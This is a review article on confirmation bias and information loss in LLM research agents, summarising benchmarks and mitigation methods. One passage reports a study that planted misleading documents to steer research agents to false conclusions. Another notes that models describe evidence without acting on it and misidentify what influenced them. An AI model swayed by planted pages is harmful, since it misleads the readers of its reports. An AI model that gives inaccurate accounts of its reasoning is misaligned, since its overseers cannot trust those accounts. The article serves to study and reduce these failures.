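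Suppose two agents search the bridge pool, and one opens mostly 1931 pages while the other opens mostly 1932 pages. A successful correction brings both estimates to −0.20, so the corrected estimates are the same even though the agents read very different evidence. Xiao and colleagues prove more generally that if an estimate gives the same pool target on average under every search policy, comparing two such estimates cannot show what changing the policy did.

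To measure that effect, they varied how documents were chosen and when the search ended. Either the agent's policy chose the documents or every document had an equal chance, and either the agent could stop early or it had to complete ten rounds. They ran all four combinations three times for each of 200 medical questions with each of two models, for a total of 4,800 searches. The effect of the agent's selection is the Opened Mean when the agent chose the documents minus the Opened Mean when every document had an equal chance, with both searches lasting ten rounds.

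Selection shifted the evidence fairly consistently across repeats of the same question, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.68 (1 means the effects repeat exactly, and values near 0 mean they do not repeat). The correlation for stopping was only 0.10, so the effect of stopping early on a given question was mostly unpredictable. The differences between corrected estimates had rank correlations of only 0.24 to 0.27 with the selection effects that Xiao and colleagues measured directly.

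If one model remembers 1931 and another remembers 1932, correcting the evidence each one reads would remove the difference that a study of memory is meant to find. Xiao and colleagues varied the search policy and the order of the documents, but not what the models believed. Their results show that one-sided selection can mislead a report's reader, but not that memory causes such selection.

### How much of what an agent reads survives

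Models also lose information between reading sources and writing the report. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss by scoring the retrieved material and the final report against the same checklist. Each checklist came from links between Wikipedia articles and had one item for each relation between two subjects. For a report on the origins of roguelike video games, one item was that the 1980 game *Rogue* gave the genre its name.

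They tested seven models on 24 research questions, using a fixed copy of Wikipedia and the same search tools and limits. An item counted as retained if both the retrieved material and the report fully covered it. The table also groups items by how many links they are from the main subject. Report lengths are averages over all 144 questions.

| Model | All items retained | One link away | Two links away | Three links away | Report length in words |
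|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 65.6% | 88.1% | 63.0% | 45.8% | 2,302 |
| MiniMax M3 | 56.7% | 79.0% | 55.2% | 35.4% | 1,995 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.5% | 89.8% | 49.6% | 32.8% | 1,477 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.7% | 74.7% | 52.0% | 34.0% | 1,380 |
| GLM 5.2 | 52.0% | 84.1% | 49.6% | 30.1% | 1,599 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7% | 66.5% | 48.4% | 22.9% | 630 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 36.4% | 66.3% | 28.8% | 16.0% | 859 |

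Even the best model left out about a third of what it had retrieved, and across all seven models the loss was 47.0%. Every model kept the closest relations most often. Report length explains only part of the difference between models, since Gemma kept more than Qwen3.7 Plus even though its reports were shorter.

A broader search did not guarantee a broader report either. Qwen3.7 Plus scored higher than Qwen3.8 Max for the breadth of the material it retrieved (52.9% to 49.4%) but lower for the breadth of its reports (33.8% to 44.4%), so someone who saw only the reports might have blamed its search for the narrower coverage.

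These figures measure how much the models lost, not whether they lost more on one side of a disagreement. The checklist items are separate facts from Wikipedia, so none of them is a dissenting view. Heavy loss can still make a report one-sided by chance. Checklist items survived at an average rate of 53%. If each of the bridge agent's three dissenting pages had the same chance of surviving, at most one would survive in about 46% of reports. A missing dissenting page is therefore weak evidence of bias unless agreeing pages survive more often.

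Memory could also inflate the retention rates. A model might write that *Rogue* gave the genre its name because it learned the fact in training, and the item would count as retained if a retrieved page also contained it. Asking each model the checklist questions without any pages would identify the facts it already knows, so their retention rate could be compared with that of new facts. This would test only the effect of familiarity, since new facts need not contradict anything the model learned in training.

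### Accurate reports with most of the content missing

*DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models without a search step. It took 96 published survey papers, mostly in computer science, and asked models to write a similar survey from the papers each one cited. It checked the result against about 200 points from the original survey. A correct point earned 1, an omitted point 0 and an incorrect point −1. A report could earn full marks for a group of points without covering every one, so the scoring allowed for some selection.

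Models wrote in one of two ways. In the first, they read a summary of every source and wrote the whole survey in one pass. In the second, they planned the survey, chose important papers to read in full for each section, and wrote the sections in turn. The second method raised the overall score of Qwen3-235B from 24.8% to 35.5% and that of GPT-5.2 from 28.3% to 33.3%. GPT-5.2's score rose to 37.0% when Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks on which it did not write out the full final text. The original surveys scored 96.1%.

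With the second method, the reports' precision was between 90% and 95%, so most of what they included was correct. They scored low mainly because of what they left out, which shows that a report can be accurate almost throughout and still omit most of what an expert would include. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may cover more.

With both writing methods, the models wrote mainly from summaries and read only selected papers in full. The bridge example left out this summarizing stage. If a summary omits a page's date for the bridge, the model writing the report may never see the disagreement, even though the agent opened the page. A log of opened pages would therefore overstate what the writing model saw. Summarizing can be a large part of an agent's work. When Huang and colleagues ran Open Deep Research with DeepSeek V4 Flash, about 92% of the model's responses were summaries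 of web pages.

### Reports that pass over a conflict

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 check the complete logs of 100 runs from each of two research agents for errors. One error category covered runs in which the agent overlooked conflicting sources or relied too heavily on one source, typically one that was prominent or that it had found early. GPT-5 found this error in 10 runs of Open Deep Research, which also used GPT-5, and in 23 runs of Step Deep Research, which used Step-3.5-Flash.

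These counts do not measure how often agents ignore conflicts when they find them, because some questions may have produced no conflicting sources. The category also combines two faults, and an agent can rely on one source without dismissing any other. Yu and colleagues link the error to when and where the agent encountered a source, but they did not test what the models believed beforehand.

Another of their categories, *synthesis hallucination*, does involve memory. It covers reports containing claims that the retrieved evidence does not support, often because the model filled a gap with what it learned in training. In Open Deep Research, 9 of the 10 runs with neglected conflicts also had this fault, compared with 25 of all 100 runs. In Step Deep Research, 18 of the 23 runs with neglected conflicts had it, but so did 80 of all 100 runs, so the overlap was about what chance would produce.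 The Open Deep Research result fits the idea that a model prefers its memory when sources disagree. But it rests on ten runs, all of which also drifted from the user's original goal, so they may have been poor runs in general.

Xiao and colleagues credit *DeepFact* (2026) with documenting reports whose citations support their claims but conflict with broader scientific evidence. *DeepFact* introduces a collection of claims from research reports, each with a label and a written justification that others can challenge and correct. It also introduces an agent that verifies claims in several steps. On this collection, the agent was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an established fact-checking method.

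Checking a claim against wider evidence could reveal that the bridge did not open in 1931, which a check of the cited page alone would miss. It might still miss the four kinds of omission. For example, the statement that sources differ between 1931 and 1932 would pass, because it is true however many pages support each year.

### The inference from belief to omission

None of these studies compares how often a model cites pages that agree with its closed-book answer and pages that disagree. The link between memory and omission is therefore an inference from two separate findings, that some models give extra weight to pages that match their memory and that agents leave out much of what they read. It is plausible that models drop pages that contradict their memory, but they could instead drop pages that match it. For example, a model that treats a remembered date as common knowledge might state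 it without a citation and cite only the pages that dispute it.

A direct test would skip the search and give the same pages to two models, one that gives the date as 1931 from memory and one that gives it as 1932. Each model would write a report with citations. The experimenter would record whether the model cited each page for the date, cited it only for a side fact, mentioned it only in a caveat, or left it out. The experimenter would also record whether the report said how many pages supported each date.

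Comparing the two models can separate the effect of memory from the effect of page quality. The invented results below give the share of pages that each model cites for the date.

| Model's closed-book answer | Cites 1931 pages | Cites 1932 pages | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 80% | 50% | 4 |
| 1932 | 67% | 67% | 1 |

The square-root calculation that separated page order from memory in the 2023 experiments also applies here, and gives a factor of 2 each for the better quality of the 1931 pages and for agreement with memory. The second model's citations look balanced on their own, but it cites the weaker pages as often as the better ones because the weaker pages match its memory.

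A well-founded prior could produce part of this difference, since a model that reasonably concludes the date is 1931 will cite more pages that support it. The experimenter could also ask each model to list every page that gives a date, along with that date, whatever the model concludes. If dissenting pages were still missing more often from that list, a well-founded prior would not justify the omissions.

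## Ways to reduce the preference and what they cost

A developer could stop a model from favouring its memory by making it accept whatever answer a page gives, but the model would then accept false answers too. Developers therefore need to test any remedy both when the page is right and the model's memory is wrong, and when the reverse is true.

### Accepting corrections and accepting errors

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and place names. Each model answered from memory, then again with a document that contained either the correct answer or an altered one. In one document, they changed the maximum daily dose of olanzapine from 30 mg to other values. GPT-4o accepted 45 mg, but when the document gave 300 mg, it went back to its answer from memory, 20 mg.

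When only the closed-book answer was right, GPT-4o gave the document's wrong answer 61% of the time and GPT-3.5 63%. The paper's headline figure of "over 60%" applies only to these two models. The others ranged from 31% for Claude Opus to 53% for Llama 3. When only the document was right, the six models kept their wrong closed-book answers 4% to 7% of the time.

Models accepted an altered answer less often the further it was from the truth. They also accepted it less often when they had given their own closed-book answer a high probability, but this effect was weak. A probability 10 percentage points higher lowered acceptance by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

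Newer models still accept many false passages. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.1 on questions about news events, with passages written by Gemini 3 Flash. Under their basic prompt, a model could use both the passage and its own knowledge, and had to give the answer it believed. Under a second prompt, Verify, it had to check whether the passage was reliable and then either answer from it or decline to answer. The table covers events from before the models' training ended.

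| Model | False answer adopted, basic prompt | False answer adopted, Verify | Correct with true passage, basic prompt | Correct with true passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |

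These rates include questions that the models could not answer from memory, so they are not directly comparable with the ClashEval figures. They are more useful for comparing prompts. The Verify prompt made every model worse with both kinds of passage. With it, GPT-5.1 adopted more false answers and often declined to answer when the passage was true.

The likely reason is that Verify combined a check with a rule that the passage takes priority over memory. In a separate test on 902 questions about more recent events, the priority rule without the check made models adopt false answers more often, and switching to Verify then reduced this in all five models tested.

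Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the model to give priority to its own knowledge. It restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that models had lost under Verify, while accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point. But that average includes many questions the models already knew. Any loss of accuracy would occur mainly on questions where a model is confidently wrong, which are the ones that matter for confirmation bias.

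Research agents can also be too receptive to what they read. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) planted misleading documents for six combinations of agent software and language model. Without the documents, no agent reached the false conclusion. One document produced it in 54.7% of cases on average, and five raised the rate only to 58.3%. Making agents yield more readily to each page that disagrees with them could therefore make them even easier to mislead.

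### Choosing the more confident answer

Wu and colleagues tested a way to choose between memory and a document. The model answers once without the document and once with it, and a program keeps the answer whose tokens had the higher average probability. However, answers given with a document almost always had high probabilities, so this comparison favoured the document. A second version ranked each answer's average probability against those of other answers produced the same way, with or without a document, and compared the percentiles.

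The table gives the error rates for each kind of conflict, calculated from their pooled results.

| Method | GPT-4o, false document accepted | GPT-4o, wrong memory kept | Llama 3, false document accepted | Llama 3, wrong memory kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61% | 4% | 53% | 4% |
| Compare probabilities | 39% | 9% | 47% | 9% |
| Compare percentiles | 21% | 17% | 22% | 38% |

The percentile version raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also made the model four times as likely to keep a wrong memory. Returning to memory at random, at a rate that kept just as many wrong memories, gave an accuracy of only 57.5%, so the model's confidence helped identify the better answer.

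Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often documents are wrong. ClashEval gave equal weight to conflicts where the document was wrong and conflicts where the model's memory was wrong. Counting only the two errors in the table, the percentile version does more good than harm for GPT-4o only if the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of such conflicts.

### Subtracting memory from the answer

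Jin and colleagues tried to weaken the influence of the model's memory while it writes its answer. Their method, *Conflict-Disentangle Contrastive Decoding*, has two versions for two kinds of conflict. One version handles conflicts between memory and pages.

1. The model scores each possible next token with the pages in its context.
2. It scores the same tokens without the pages, so that these scores reflect only its memory.
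3. The method multiplies the memory scores by a number α and subtracts them from the scores with the pages.
4. The model writes the token with the highest remaining score, and the process repeats.

In symbols, with z for a token's score:

adjusted score = z(with pages) − α × z(without pages)

In the bridge example, the method divides the odds after reading by the prior odds raised to the power α. An unbiased reader with prior odds of 4 to 1 for 1931 finishes the three pages at 1.33 to 1. If α is 0.5, the method halves those odds to 0.67 to 1 and changes the answer to 1932. The reader who halved the factor for dissenting pages finishes at 5.33 to 1 and still answers 1931 after the method reduces the odds to 2.67 to 1. The method weakens the prior whether or not it is well founded, and it does not correct the unequal treatment of pages.

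Jin and colleagues tested this version on LLaMA2 7B, using only questions the model had answered wrongly from memory. With α at 0.5, the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's answer rose from 43.6% to 45.7% on search questions and from 56.6% to 59.3% on trivia questions. These gains are small given that the model's memory was always wrong, and the test could not measure how many right answers the method would have overturned.

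The other version deals with conflicts between true and misleading pages, and it requires training. Jin and colleagues trained one copy of the model to give true answers from mixed evidence and another to give misleading ones. They then subtracted a multiple of the second copy's scores from the first copy's. On search questions, the same measure of correctness rose from 42.6% to 72.4%.

Most of this improvement came from training on conflicting evidence, which reached 69.8% without the subtraction. ChatGPT wrote the misleading passages, while the true ones came from Wikipedia, so the trained model may have partly learned to recognise ChatGPT's style. If so, a false page written by a person might fool it more easily.

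### Contrasting one page with another

In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) compare pages with each other instead of with the model's memory. Their four-step method needs no training.

1. The model reads each page alone and judges whether it contains enough information to answer the question. The probability it gives to "yes" is the page's document confidence, between 0 and 1.
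2. Before writing each token, the model predicts that token from each page alone. The page's token confidence is close to 1 if the prediction concentrates on a few tokens and close to 0 if it is widely spread.
3. The method adds the two confidences for each page and finds the pages with the highest and lowest totals.
4. It takes the token scores from reading all the pages together and adds the difference between the predictions from those two pages, multiplied by the gap between their totals.

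With s for a page's total confidence, the formula is:

adjusted score = z(all pages) + (s_high − s_low) × (z_high − z_low)

The main test used 568 questions about invented company facts, such as how much a supermarket had reduced its food waste. Each set of documents included one with the correct current answer and others that were false, outdated or irrelevant. The method raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small 2026 model, from 17.8% to 21.5% with five documents and from 10.6% to 13.0% with ten. On four standard question sets, the gains were below two percentage points for all three models tested.

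Document confidence accounted for most of the improvement. With five documents, Qwen3.5-2B scored 16.7% on the company questions using the full method, 10.4% without document confidence, and 11.4% with ordinary decoding. But document confidence measures whether a page seems to answer the question, and a false page can do that as clearly as a true one. This may help explain why the models still got about 80% or more of the company questions wrong.

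The experiment also can't show whether the method reduces confirmation bias, because the models answered none of the company questions correctly without documents and so had no useful memory to favour. On real questions, a model might rate a page as more sufficient because the page agrees with its memory, and the method would then amplify the bias.

The same study tested an older decoding method that, like the first version of Jin and colleagues' method, contrasts the model's predictions with and without documents. It hardly changed Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy with five documents, which went from 55.0% to 55.2% on search questions and from 50.9% to 50.6% on PopQA. Subtracting memory may therefore do little for newer models on ordinary questions, where memory is sometimes right.

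Decoding methods require access to token scores, which some commercial models do not provide. Contrasting pages also requires the model to make a separate prediction from each page for every token of the answer, so the amount of computation grows with the number of pages.

### Teaching a model to test the opposite

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions from research on human reasoning in their version of Wason's number game. Under *Think-in-Opposites*, the model had to pick a property of its last set of numbers and propose a set with the opposite property. Under *Dual-Goal*, it had to discover two rules at once, one for sets that fit the hidden rule and one for sets that do not.

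They report that the instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but this average covers only the six model configurations that reasoned before answering. Among the five that did not, average success rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites and fell to 13% with Dual-Goal. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved from 73% to 78% with either instruction. The instructions could also increase token use; with Dual-Goal, Qwen3-8B wrote about twice as many tokens per turn in reasoning mode.

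To make the instruction unnecessary, the researchers recorded how Qwen3 models chose tests under Think-in-Opposites, then trained the same models to make those choices without being told to. The trained models did better at the number game. They also improved at a different game, in which a player works out which objects activate a machine, but less than with an instruction written for that game.

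Some of the benefit carried over to mathematics. When told that an answer was wrong and given up to five more attempts, the trained 8-billion-parameter model solved 60% of one set of competition problems, compared with 33% for the untrained version. On a harder set, the trained model solved 40% and the untrained version 30%. The 32-billion-parameter model improved by 7 and 2 percentage points on the two sets, but neither gain was statistically significant.

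In all of these tasks the feedback was reliable, so a model never had to decide whether to believe it. A retrieved page that contradicts memory, however, may be wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues did not test question answering or research agents. Their training might lead an agent to search for 1932 as well as 1931, much as instructions to seek counter-evidence helped some of the agents that Xiao and Yu tested. But there is no direct reason to expect the training to make the agent better at weighing the pages it finds.

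### Longer reasoning

The DERELAB logic problems provide the clearest evidence that reasoning before answering can help a model revise its answer. Sadhu and colleagues compared accuracy after supporting facts with accuracy after defeating facts, and found a statistically significant gap in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type. These gaps ranged from under 1 to 94 percentage points, so the count is a poor measure of their size.

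Extended reasoning almost eliminated Qwen3-32B's gap on rules with exceptions and reduced it from 30 points to 7 on problems about categories and their inherited properties. It also made the model much less likely to keep its first answer for a whole conversation. In conversations about rules with exceptions where the right answer changed, the rate fell from 48% to 3%.

Reasoning did not help every model, since GPT-5-mini often recognised weakening evidence but did not revise its answer. Llama-3.1-70B did the same, correctly describing 85% of the defeating facts but answering correctly after only 15% of them. Asking models to assess the evidence before answering did not solve the problem. When Qwen3-32B did this without extended reasoning, its gap on rules with exceptions grew from 67 to 82 points.

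The beliefs in DERELAB came from the conversation, not from training, and the model was given a ranking that determined which source to follow when sources of differing reliability disagreed. Real pages are a harder test because they rarely come with such a ranking. Step-by-step reasoning brought no clear benefit in Naphade's GroupQA experiments, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, had the largest increase in false answers under the Verify prompt. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule about which evidence to follow, but it may also make the model apply a bad rule more consistently.

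### Writing a report from both sides

Developers of research agents can also change the steps between reading and writing. None of the experiments described so far tested the following four changes in a complete research agent, but several tested assumptions behind them.

**Separate summaries for each side.** The agent could use a separate model call to read each page and record the date it gives and the evidence for it. A program would group the records by date, and further calls would summarise the case for 1931 and the case for 1932 before the agent wrote its conclusion. Reading pages separately should limit the influence of memory, because even the 2023 models usually followed a page that contradicted their memory when they saw no page that agreed with it.

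The summaries can hide how many pages support each answer, however. If the agent reduces eight pages for 1931 and twelve for 1932 to one summary each, the model sees one text per side, as in the test by Xie and colleagues with one page on each side. GPT-4 kept its memory answer more often in that test than when they added a second dissenting page. Each summary should therefore state how many independent pages support it. Giving both sides equal space could also make one poor page look as strong as many good ones.

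**Removal of duplicate pages.** An agent could show repeated text once and list everyone who published it. Experiments by Schuster and colleagues support this approach. A repeated fictional table influenced models far more than a single copy attributed to two users. They also trained models to resist repetition, which would help when an agent misses a duplicate.

An agent that merges pages too readily discards real support. Calculations by Shao and colleagues showed that reports that partly copy one another can still be stronger evidence together than a single report. For example, two newspapers may share a paragraph even though each checked the date itself. An agent could keep both as separate sources if they cite different records, and merge them if one only repeats the other. It has no comparable way to remove the overlap between a page and the agent's own training text.

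**Shuffling the page order** prevents the search engine's ranking from always giving the same side the best position, but a single shuffle still gives one side that advantage by chance. To reduce the effect of position on a single report, the agent would have to answer several times with the pages in different orders and combine the results. For two pages, averaging the log odds from both orders cancels the position factor calculated from the 2023 experiments. The memory factor remains because the model favours the page that agrees with its memory in both orders.

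Having the model answer several times with the pages shuffled multiplies the amount of reading and discards any information about relevance in the original ranking. However, it helps identify answers that change with page order, which the report should not state confidently.

The agent could give a specific reason for setting aside each page that contradicts its conclusion, such as "gives the opening date of the approach road". The program that grouped the pages should list them, so that the agent can't leave out a page it has already dismissed. Readers would then see the disagreement even if giving reasons did not change the agent's conclusion.

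The reasons a model gives may be unreliable. A model can describe evidence correctly without acting on it, as GPT-5-mini did, and Llama-3.1-70B usually misidentified the document that had influenced it most. Working through a checklist may also make a model too confident. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found a sign of this when they tested DeepSeek's chat model on 30 pairs of computer functions, each pair made up of a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. The model judged 10 pairs correctly without help and 11 with notes from a code-analysis program. When it had to work through the notes as a checklist, it judged only 5 or 6 pairs correctly, because it declared more functions safe after finishing the list.

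The most promising prompt instruction failed when Liu and Gao tested it on new code. Checking the notes in a separate call worked better in their main experiments, where some notes falsely claimed that the code contained a safety check. They had the model compare each note with the code, then showed it the failed notes before it gave its verdict. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points when the notes were false, without reducing it when they were true. A second model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

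A research agent could check its reasons for rejecting pages in the same way, with a model call that is given the page and the stated reason but not the draft report. The page would be enough to check whether it describes the approach road, but not whether its author copied the date from a faulty guidebook. The agent would have to find the guidebook before rejecting the page for that reason.
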